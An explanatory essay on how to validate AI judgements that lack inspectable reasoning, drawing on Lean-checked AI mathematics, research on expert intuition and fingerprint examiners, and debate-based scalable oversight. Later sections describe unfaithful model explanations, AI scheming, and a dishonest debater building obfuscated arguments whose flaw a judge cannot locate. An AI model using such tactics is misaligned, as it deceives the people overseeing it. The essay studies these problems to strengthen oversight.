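# How to validate AI judgements whose reasoning cannot be inspected step by step

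## What is a judgement whose reasoning cannot be inspected?

To validate a judgement is to find out whether it is right, or how often judgements of that sort are right. We usually validate an argument by checking its steps. Many outputs of AI systems have no steps to check, because they rest on patterns learned from a very large number of examples. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined a part that people can inspect with a part that they can't. Its tree search explored possible moves and replies, which anyone who knows the rules can follow as a series of board positions. But the search could not run to the end of every possible game, so a neural network scored how promising positions were along the way. Each score depended on what the network had learned from an enormous number of games. An engineer can print out all the network's internal settings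 without finding a reason why a particular position is good for White.

The network's score is a tacit judgement (also called holistic or intuitive), a conclusion that its maker reaches by learned pattern recognition and cannot justify step by step. The tree search yields an explicit argument, a conclusion with stated premises and steps that a person can check one at a time. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowing in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and later summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell." For example, people recognise a familiar face among a thousand others but usually can't say how. Polanyi also held that all knowledge is rooted in tacit knowledge.

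In *Debate update*, the AI safety researchers Barnes and Christiano apply a similar division to machines. Their working hypothesis is that there are broadly two ways to know things. One is step-by-step reasoning about implications, as in logic and computation, and the other is learning and generalising from data, as in pattern matching. They were testing debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge, though people played the debaters in their experiments. Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the general name for methods that help people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Such methods often rely on decomposition, which means splitting a question into smaller ones that a person can judge and then combining the answers. For decomposition to work, somebody first has to turn what the system learned from data into steps.

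Barnes and Christiano doubt that this is always possible. They think human experts are often justified in being 90% confident, but can far less often write down, in reasonable time, an argument that would justify the same confidence to a layperson. Experts have concepts that laypeople lack, and often trust them from experience without having derived them from anything simpler. Barnes and Christiano don't count such situations, but their claim is modest.

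### Three ways for the reasons to be missing

Sometimes a system gives no reasons. AlphaGo's network produced a number. An image classifier that processes a medical scan gives a label, perhaps with a probability, and a doctor who wants to know why has nothing further to examine.

In other cases the system gives reasons, but they did not produce the answer. A language model will nearly always argue for its verdict if a user asks, and many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer, and researchers have found models giving unfaithful ones. A programmer could easily make AlphaGo give unfaithful explanations too, by running the tree search until it found a few continuations that agree with the network's score, then displaying those as the explanation. A spectator might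 find them persuasive but would learn almost nothing about why the network rated the position as it did. Barnes and Christiano point out that even an honest debater may have to defend a conclusion with an argument unlike the reasoning that led to it, because that reasoning used instinctive shortcuts that the judge cannot assess.

If the argument a system gives for its judgement is sound, the conclusion holds, however the system reached it. But a reader who finds a flaw in the argument has learned little about the conclusion, because the judgement never depended on that argument. It is therefore a mistake, though a fairly natural one, to reject a good judgement because the justification attached to it was weak.

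An AI's judgement may also rest on real reasons that no human can follow. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute raise this concern about research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they warn that AI systems' solutions may rest on arguments people cannot understand, so nobody could find the errors. They also expect the safety assessments that AI agents assemble to drift towards concepts and structures unfamiliar to people. Such an argument is not strictly a tacit judgement, because its steps exist even if no human can follow them. The difference matters in practice because a computer may be able to check those steps if someone can put them into a formal language, which is not possible when the AI gives only a number.

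### Checking an answer of unknown origin

People can check an answer without knowing where it came from. If a program prints two numbers as the factors of a 300-digit number, a reader can multiply them to check, whether the program found them by a clever algorithm or a lucky guess. Mathematicians have long checked results this way, for example by proving formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan had written down without proof.

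A much larger case is OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on October 6, 2026, most of them written by an unreleased AI model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems to the model and sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Little is public about how the model produced them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI did not name the model or publish the prompts. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, mentions ten summaries of the model's reasoning for the whole batch.

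None of this matters for some of the results, because OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. If the Lean version passes, the theorem stated in it follows, and a mathematician can use that theorem without having to trust the model. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, a figure from OpenAI's own repository.

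OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722, because of a single wrong sign. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It says an internal audit found the errors, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae credits outside experts. Three in 722 can't be taken as the error rate, because there is no sign that anyone has checked all the other papers as carefully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean check.

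Human readers may struggle to close that gap. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Still, the manuscript has steps, and a Lean version could settle whether they hold.

A Lean check certifies only the formal version of a proof, so a person still has to compare that version with what the paper claims in words. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, along with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks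 the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If so, the result stands, but the mathematicians who studied the paper to understand the result were reading a different proof from the one Lean checked.

A more serious complaint concerns OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underpins much of particle physics. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists mathematically, which is part of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Once the Lean code was public, a blog post, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, objected that the code establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the problem explicitly rules out unless further properties come with it. A follow-up, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, says that the physicists who handled the release mainly checked that the Lean code agrees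 with the claims in words. Both posts are polemical and use the word "fraudulent", so they are not neutral sources on OpenAI's motives. But a specialist can test the objection by comparing the statement proved in the code with the official problem description, which is far less work than reading the 1,147-page manuscript.

### Validation and explanation

An explanation of a judgement describes how it came about. The explanation can be complete and accurate even when the judgement is wrong, as when an engineer works out exactly which smudge on a scan caused a network to output a false tumour diagnosis. A validation gives grounds for believing that the judgement is right, but it may not show how the judgement came about, just as a proof that passes in Lean can validate a theorem without explaining anything.

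Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, distinguishes two places to look for such grounds, the output and the process that produced it. An evaluation is output-focused to the extent that it examines the output, and process-focused to the extent that it examines the process. In his example, some professors write a string theory textbook, and somebody wants to know whether it is broadly accurate and up to date. They could read the book, which is output-focused, or ask who the professors are and how they worked, which is process-focused. Most real evaluation mixes the two, and the process matters more as the ability to evaluate the output gets weaker.

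Running Lean is almost purely output-focused evaluation. A mathematician deciding whether to work for a month on a manuscript without a Lean version will also want to know about the process, especially how often this model's finished-looking proofs turn out to be wrong. That is hard to estimate from the release because OpenAI published the results it judged significant and left out the problems the model failed to solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Sutherland has asked for those as well. For an earlier, smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said it had helped prepare the manuscripts and took responsibility for their correctness. This is a familiar kind of process evidence from humans. Carlsmith expects such evidence to be scarcer with AI systems, because researchers often have good grounds to think a colleague is honestly trying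 to do good work but may lack them for a model.

The obvious way to test a judge that gives no reasons is black-box validation, which compares the judge's answers with ground truth (correct answers known independently of the judgement under test) and ignores how the judge reached them. On each test case, this is output-focused. But when someone uses the score as a reason to trust a new answer for which they have no ground truth, they are treating the score as evidence about the judge's process. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the new case resembles the test cases, because the judge may have scored well by using a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the test data but not in the cases that matter.

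If the judge states probabilities, the tester can also measure its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the events to which a well-calibrated judge gives an 80% probability should happen. If there is no ground truth, the tester can still run a consistency check, which tests whether several of the judge's answers can all be true together.

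### Which outputs the problem concerns

The task determines how many of these tests are available. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, so success is verifiable and experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about what counts as a good answer.

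Fuzziness alone need not make a task hard to supervise. Hardly anyone could write down what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people can still tell at a glance whether a label is right. Supervision is harder when a task has no clear evaluation criteria and human judgement on it is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their example is the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves. Physicists in the 19th century widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Experiments are less effective at correcting such errors in fields where hypotheses are harder to test, such as psychology.

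"Tacit" describes how a judge reached a judgement, while "fuzzy" describes a task for which it is hard for anyone else to say what a right answer would be. The bus label is tacit, but checking it takes a second. A theorem may begin as a tacit judgement by an unreleased model and end as a Lean proof that a computer can check. A policy analysis deals with a fuzzy question, but if its premises are written out, a critic can at least challenge them one by one. Validation is hard when neither the output nor the steps behind it can be checked.

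An AI research agent's verdict that one line of work is more promising than another can be a judgement of this kind. So can an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective), which is the central example in Bowkis and colleagues' paper. Researchers cannot test for scheming by giving the system a chance to do serious harm, so they run substitute tests, for example of its honesty. Someone then has to judge how much can be learned from the results about its behaviour in the situations that matter. Carlsmith has similar doubts about conceptual research, where people evaluate work mainly by thinking about it, which he regards as a comparatively weak method.

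Some outputs become checkable with time. For example, anyone can check a forecast of next year's election the day after the vote. But an error in an assessment that an AI system is safe to deploy might become apparent only after deployment, when the system causes the harm that the assessment was supposed to rule out.

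## How is the intuition of human experts validated?

People relied on tacit judgements from doctors, firefighters and other experts long before AI systems made them. Psychologists have studied these judgements since the 1940s, and for much of that time two schools drew nearly opposite conclusions. One school, which included Gary Klein, admired expert intuition and tried to learn from it. The other, which included Daniel Kahneman, kept finding that a simple formula did at least as well. Kahneman and Klein spent several years trying to identify what they disagreed about. In 2009 they reported in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that they agreed on most of the issues that mattered and that their sharpest differences were emotional.

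### Firefighters and nurses

Klein's view came from studying the commanders of firefighting crews. Commanders at a fire have no time to list their options, so Klein and his colleagues expected them to compare only two, but the commanders usually came up with just one. They recognise a situation as similar to others they have met or imagined over a decade or more, and a plausible action comes to mind. They imagine carrying it out. If it seems to work they do it, and if it has a flaw they try to fix it. They move on to the next most plausible action only if they can't fix the first. The researchers called this process recognition-primed decision. AlphaGo's mix of learned judgement and search is similar.

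Other researchers in Klein's school studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they knew. The researchers went through particular incidents with them in detail and drew up a list of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at a second hospital and then built a training programme on them.

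The blood tests showed that the nurses were right, and the interviews recovered many of their reasons, which is about the best outcome one could hope for with a tacit judgement. But Larrick and Feiler (2015) note in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experts' accounts of their strategies are often incomplete or even wrong, so researchers who try to build models of expert judgement into AI systems need several techniques.

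Explicit cues can also make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from a photograph, from a written list of everything visible in the photograph, or from the list followed by the photograph. Junior doctors were more accurate when they read the list first. Dermatologists and family doctors were less accurate with the list, although every item on it was true. They apparently had a routine for picking out the features that mattered, and the list disrupted it.

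Klein's studies give less information about how accurate the experts were. Researchers in his school usually choose experts by their reputation among colleagues, backed by an unquantified history of good results. Larrick and Feiler warn that a person's reasoning can be coherent and even eloquent yet unrelated to performance, and give the example of an astrologer.

### Clinicians and formulas

Kahneman's scepticism goes back to a book that the psychologist Paul Meehl published in 1954. Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting something about a person, such as whether they would do well at college or become violent. In a clinical prediction, an expert looks over the person's file and forms an opinion, while in a statistical prediction, someone puts a few facts from the file into an equation. The equations were more accurate in almost every case, even though they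 used only part of the information the clinicians had.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 such studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction, which uses any formula or fixed rule, was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' prediction. It did better in 63 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

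In nearly half the studies, the clinicians did about as well as the formula. Where the formula did better, much of its advantage came from consistency, since people often reach different conclusions when they see the same file twice. The clinicians apparently didn't do worse because they overlooked a decisive clue. Kahneman and Klein say that research of this kind has never produced a clear case of clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used.

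In an experiment published in 1970, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. He knew the patients' diagnoses independently. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted that clinician's judgements from the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Because each equation was based only on a clinician's judgements, the clinicians must have known something useful but applied it unevenly from case to case.

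Kahneman and Klein say that replacing expert judgement with a formula requires confidence in the list of variables, a reliable and measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and a low risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. Testing an expert against ground truth requires much the same things. Where they are missing, a tacit judgement is hard both to replace and to validate.

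### When to expect real skill

Kahneman and Klein reconciled the two bodies of research with two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are signs that reliably go with what the expert is judging, even if the expert can't name them. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

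Fireground commanders meet both conditions reasonably well. A burning building very probably gives some sign before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether it did. Investors who pick individual stocks get feedback that is at least as clear, but their environment is not regular enough to learn from. If public information could predict a share price, the price would already reflect that information, so investors can't learn to predict it through practice. Long-term political forecasters also lack a regular environment, and their feedback takes years to arrive. In Philip Tetlock's study of such forecasts, highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

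Prompt feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had a hunch about which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands, so he gave them the disease and his record would have looked excellent as a result.

Experts may be skilled at only some of their profession's tasks. The psychologist James Shanteau reviewed research on many occupations and sorted them by whether experienced practitioners performed well. Livestock judges, astronomers and test pilots did, while stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts did not. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Auditors, for example, may be expert with hard figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise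 and think it is usual. They also think that neither the professionals nor the people watching them can easily tell which tasks the skill covers.

Kahneman and Klein conclude that subjective confidence is an unreliable guide to accuracy, so experts cannot reliably feel the difference between a skilled judgement and a guess. Kahneman learned this as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how they would do. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the information fits together, and even flimsy information may fit together very well. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time.

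Kahneman and Klein therefore advise looking at the environment and at the expert's history of learning it. This works better for ruling out a claim to skill than for establishing one. For example, baseball scouts had ample opportunity to learn good judgement but were still too impressed by a player's appearance. Finding the experts' error rate also requires testing them, because nobody can work it out from the two conditions.

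### Fingerprint examiners as black boxes

Forensic science went about a century without testing how well fingerprint examiners perform. An examiner compares a print from a crime scene, often small or smudged, with a clearer print from a known person and decides whether the same finger made both. No numerical standard sets how much similarity is enough. *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints* recounts that people sometimes claimed the method was infallible when experienced examiners used it. Then the FBI matched a print from the 2004 Madrid train bombings to the wrong man, and an FBI review committee recommended such testing.

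*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of scientific advisers (PCAST), made the broader argument for such tests. It assessed seven methods of matching evidence to a source, with a view to whether courts should admit the results. PCAST held that the only way to validate a method that relies heavily on human judgement is to give enough examiners enough realistic problems and count how often they are right.

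Several forensic organisations replied that other evidence could show that their methods work. In an addendum, PCAST (2017) answered that neither studies showing every fingerprint to be unique, nor experience, nor professional certification can establish that examiners match fingerprints correctly. It found good evidence for fingerprints and simple DNA samples, but no supporting studies for bitemarks, shoeprints or hair comparison. In real cases where FBI examiners had found two hairs indistinguishable under a microscope, later DNA tests showed that 11% of these pairs came from different people.

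The FBI (2016) objected that PCAST had made up its own criteria and had not said how many black-box studies a method needs. The second objection was reasonable. PCAST found only one well-designed study of firearms analysis and judged this insufficient because results should be reproducible, so presumably the minimum is two. PCAST had a stronger case for requiring empirical testing. According to PCAST, none of the organisations that said a subjective method could do without such testing named another way to validate it.

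Important evidence on fingerprints came from a study that followed from the FBI committee's recommendation. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 practising examiners with a median of 10 years' experience. Each received about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The researchers knew that the same finger had made both prints in 520 pairs and that different fingers had made them in the other 224. They made the different-finger pairs difficult by searching a database of more than 58 million people for prints that looked alike.

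The examiners wrongly declared a match in 6 of 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of prints from the same finger, and 85% of the examiners did so at least once. No two examiners made the same false positive error, so a second examiner working independently would have caught every one.

The 0.1% is the share of different-finger pairs that examiners called a match. A web page of the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, wrongly describes it as the share of declared matches that were wrong. That share also depends on how many of the pairs are true matches. In the study, 59% of the comparisons were of same-finger pairs, and 99.8% of declared matches were right. If only 100 of 10,000 pairs were true matches, examiners would, at the study's rates, declare about 60 correct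 matches and about 15 wrong ones, so one declared match in five would be wrong.

The examiners' sense of difficulty gave some warning of errors, but not reliably. Ulery and colleagues found that it predicted well whether a decision to rule out a match was correct. But the examiners rated only two of the six false positives as difficult, and they described 13 of the 450 false negatives as very easy or obvious.

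In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested the same examiners about seven months later to see whether they would reach the same decisions. The examiners repeated none of the four false positives included in the retest but 30% of the false negatives. Some of the errors were therefore lapses, while others probably came from something misleading in the prints. Researchers can measure this kind of consistency without knowing the correct answers, which is the idea behind the Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau index of expertise.

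A newer study found similar error rates. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues, 2025) tested 156 examiners on pairs of prints from a newer FBI database, whose size might have made false matches more likely. The examiners wrongly declared a match on 0.2% of pairs from different fingers and wrongly ruled one out on 4.2% of pairs from the same finger. One participant made most of the false matches, so the average rate is a poor guide to how often any particular examiner makes that error.

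Fingerprint examiners only partly meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. The environment is regular, and trainees can practise on prints of known origin, but in casework examiners seldom have an independent way to find out whether a decision was right. In the 2011 study, 65% of participants said they weren't aware of having wrongly ruled out a match since their training, yet most examiners did so during the test. Length of experience had no significant correlation with accuracy, which we would expect if casework teaches examiners little about their mistakes. The examiners were still accurate on the whole, but a test was needed to establish this.

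### Inconclusive answers and easy tests

Examiners can also decline to decide, either by calling a comparison inconclusive or by judging a print too poor to use. Ulery and colleagues did not count such answers as errors, because there is no ground truth about whether a print contains enough information. An examiner who answers "inconclusive" to every hard pair will therefore have a very low error rate but be of little use.

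The error rate depends heavily on how responses without a decision are counted. On the different-finger pairs in the 2025 study, 0.2% of responses were false identifications, 69.8% were correct exclusions, 12.9% were inconclusive, and in 17.2% the examiner judged that the print had no value. The error rate is 0.2% of all responses if only false identifications count as errors, 0.3% if responses without a decision are left out, and about 13% of all responses if inconclusive ones also count as errors. For the 2011 study, PCAST left out responses without a decision. *PCAST recommends more forensic science* (2016) quotes the result as one false positive in about 600, or one in 300 after allowing for statistical uncertainty.

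*Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* tested 228 trained examiners on whether they could tell if the same gun had fired two cartridges. Their definite answers were rarely wrong, but their measured performance fell markedly when the researchers included inconclusive answers. Examiners gave inconclusive answers more often when different guns had fired the cartridges, so those answers were weak evidence of innocence, which a court would miss if it treated them as no evidence either way.

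Statisticians have also proposed treating an inconclusive answer as a missing one, as a pollster would treat someone who refuses to respond. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* applies this to a study of palm prints, in which 93% of the different-source items received an "inconclusive" from at least one examiner. If examiners tend to hold back on the items they would have got wrong, the error rate on the remaining items is too low. No way of counting inconclusive answers is right for every purpose, because a wrongful conviction and a missed lead have different consequences. It is therefore sensible to report each kind of answer separately, as Hicklin and colleagues did.

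The design of the test problems can distort the error rate even more. In some firearms studies, the right gun was always among the options, so an examiner could pick the closest match and never had to consider that none was right. PCAST found that studies of this design had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than 100-fold. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a better design, in which each examiner was assigned 80 different-finger pairs and 20 same-finger pairs but did not know the proportion, so could not use it to guess.

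### Weighting experts by their record

The fingerprint studies measured how well a profession performs. Sometimes we need to know which of a few particular experts to believe, on a question nobody will be able to answer for years. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method for this called the classical model. Analysts have used it in nuclear safety and public health, and those at the observatory on Montserrat have used it to assess volcanic hazards.

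The analysts ask each expert about the quantities they care about and also about seed questions from the same field, to which they know the answers or will know them before the study ends. For each quantity an expert typically gives three numbers, which the true value should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. The analysts then use the seed questions to compute two scores:

- **Statistical accuracy** is the probability of seeing a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's stated probabilities were accurate. On 20 seed questions, about two true values should fall outside the range between the expert's lowest and highest numbers. If ten fall outside, spread evenly above and below, the score is about 0.0001.
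- **Informativeness** rewards experts for narrow ranges. Without it, experts could protect themselves by giving ranges so wide that they were useless.

The product of the two scores sets the expert's weight in the combined forecast, and anyone whose statistical accuracy is below a chosen threshold gets a weight of zero. With a suitable threshold, experts can maximise their long-run expected score only by stating their true beliefs.

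Across 33 studies since 2006, 227 of the 320 experts scored below 0.05 for statistical accuracy, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and half scored below 0.005. But 25 of the 33 studies had at least one expert with an acceptable score. In the few studies that asked experts to rank one another, the rankings correlated negatively with measured performance, which suggests that reputation is a poor way to identify the most accurate experts.

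Weighting experts by performance gave a better combined score than two simpler ways of averaging them in 26 of the 33 studies. That comparison favours performance weighting, because researchers used the same seed questions to set the weights and to score the result. They have therefore also run out-of-sample tests, in which they set the weights on some of the seed questions and score the combined forecast on the rest. Performance weighting still beat equal weighting in these tests. It lost some statistical accuracy on the new questions, but its overall advantage grew as researchers used more questions to set the weights.

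This is good evidence that a record on some questions in a field carries over to others in that field. It is weaker evidence about the questions the analysts wanted answered, because those answers are rarely known in time to be included in the test. The choice of seed questions matters a great deal. In one of the first studies, experts' performance on almanac-style general-knowledge questions did not predict how well they did in their own field.

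### A trained network as an expert

Kahneman and Klein's conditions concern learning from examples, so they apply fairly directly to networks. AlphaGo's network meets both better than any human player could. The rules of Go never change, every game ends in a clear win or loss, and the network trained on far more games than anyone could play in a lifetime.

A network needs a regular environment just as human experts do, since no amount of training will make a share price predictable from information that the price already reflects. But a network may be able to use regularities that people can't. Kahneman and Klein argue that formulas succeed in noisy environments partly because statistical methods can detect weak cues, which the formulas then apply consistently. A network may therefore succeed in a field where human experts have failed to develop skill.

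Some protections that work with human experts are weaker with networks. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to recognise that a case is unusual as a mark of real expertise, but an ordinary image classifier will assign one of its labels to any picture. Independent checking is also harder, because a second copy of the same network will mostly repeat the errors of the first, whereas a second fingerprint examiner would have caught all the false positives in the 2011 study because different people made different mistakes.

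The condition about feedback is the hardest to apply to a language model, because the feedback may concern something other than the question a user asks. During training the model gets an enormous amount of feedback on which word comes next, and later training may add feedback on whether people liked an answer or whether a program passed its tests. But it may get none on whether a promising line of research paid off, or whether a given AI system was scheming. This is fractionated expertise on a large scale, and it is hard to see from outside because the model writes equally fluently about everything. Human ratings can also mislead in the way the typhoid doctor's examinations did. If raters reward answers that merely sound right, training will produce more such answers, and the rising scores will look like growing skill.

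A judgement can be accurate even when the judge gets no feedback on the question at hand. Fingerprint examiners get little feedback in casework but still do well, because the cases resemble those they trained on. We know they do well because researchers could test them on new pairs of prints from fingers already identified. Researchers can test a network that reads medical scans in much the same way, using scans of patients whose diagnosis later became certain. To test an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is scheming, they would need a stock of comparable systems already known to be scheming or not. Without one, they have to use other questions with known answers, and those may be no closer to the question about scheming than the almanac questions were to the experts' own fields.

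## Can methods built for explicit arguments check a tacit judgement?

When there are no known answers to test a judge against, most proposals for scalable oversight ask for an argument and check that instead. They are meant for arguments far too long for anyone to read, so a person judges only small pieces.

### Debate and amplification

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a large change to a piece of software. One AI system writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The coder traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer then disputes a step that calls a library (code that other programmers wrote), and the coder cites the library's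 documentation. The reviewer answers that the live system runs a different version of the library. A human judge can look up the version and decide who is right without reading the rest of the code.

Debate saves effort because it follows only one line of dispute. Suppose that each claim in an argument rests on two smaller claims, and that it takes 20 such splits to reach claims a person can judge directly. That produces about a million claims at the bottom, but a debate reaches one of them in 20 choices. The judge still learns something about the rest because an opponent chose the path. If the conclusion is false, then either at least one of the two claims beneath it is false or they fail to support it, and the same holds for each false claim further down. An opponent who can always spot the bad claim will therefore lead the debate to a falsehood that the judge can see. Developers would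 reward whichever system wins, hoping that training then favours honest answers.

In amplification, which Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Amodei proposed in the same year, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of an AI model, and combines the answers, with no opponent involved. The person and the copies can usually do better than the model alone, so developers train a new model to imitate their combined answers. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. In the ideal version, which Christiano calls HCH (for "humans consulting HCH"), a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on.

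In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Irving describes both methods as ways to speed up a huge computation. With unlimited time, people could follow every branch of the argument. The methods are meant to reach the same result by examining only a small part of the argument.

Early proofs about debate were encouraging, but they assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Under that assumption, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate lets a judge with limited time settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are astronomically long. These results suggested that debate could work whenever a correct argument existed and a person could understand each step.

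Barnes and Christiano also closed several loopholes that they found by having people debate physics problems. A debater could make an ambiguous statement and decide later what it had meant. Their remedy for AI debaters is to save a copy of the debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can question that copy later, and the copy has no information about which part of the argument is now in dispute. Debaters could also exploit probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will favour the dishonest debater 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore score probabilities with a rule that rewards honesty on average, as Cooke's does.

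Sceptics of debate often doubt that the judge could follow the arguments. For example, someone from 1800 who had to decide whether a time traveller had played a video game that morning would need to hear about electricity, computers and the internet. Defenders reply that the judge can decide without understanding all of this, by following a single path through the argument and judging at each step whether a disputed claim is more plausible than its denial. Sceptics also worry that a simple falsehood will beat a complicated truth, as often happens in public arguments about economics. Defenders answer that the honest side can win by pointing out flaws in the falsehood, without teaching the judge the complicated truth. Debate then works if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, but the honest side must know where a flaw is to point it out.

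### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

To build one, the debater starts with an answer that may well be wrong. They choose a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and, if assumed true, be substantial enough to help support the answer. The debater asserts the claim, argues that it implies the answer, and repeats this many times. By the end, the debater is either defending something true or has many false claims to argue from. The debater never had to know which claims were false, so even an honest confession would not reveal the flaw.

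Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has published. The question is whether it has any prime factors (other than itself, if it were prime). The honest debater runs a primality test, a fast procedure that can show a number is not prime without finding its factors, and supplies a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

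- RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these two claims is false. But someone who could reliably tell which one, for any X, could keep narrowing the range until they found a factor, and that is believed to be far too hard for any ordinary computer. The honest debater can therefore say only that at least one of the claims must be wrong, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the steps in the proof that the primality test works. However far the judge goes into either argument, one side says that the step is right and the other says that it is very probably right but might not be.

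Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof means much more than failing to find a factor. They saw no such giveaway in their physics debates. They wrote out two honest arguments for comparison, and each already had around 30 claims with less than half of it expanded. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on the smallest claims, and that is probably asking too much.

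The judge therefore sees nearly the same thing in an honest argument and an obfuscated one. Both are long, and a few errors would be enough to invalidate the conclusion of either. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is right, and so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. If the obfuscated argument has 1,000 steps and one is flawed, a judge who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding the flaw.

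The honest debater could break the tie by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a flaw if there were one. Sometimes the honest debater knows this but cannot show it, for example because the knowledge rests on what Barnes and Christiano call "an intuition based on seeing many examples". A physicist who has worked through hundreds of similar problems may know that mistakes in this sort of argument are easy to spot, but the judge has not seen those problems. If the physicist asks the judge to trust the intuition, the opponent can claim to have the opposite intuition, and the judge has to decide which expert to believe. The physicist's past results might settle that, but the judge would then be relying on a track record rather than an argument.

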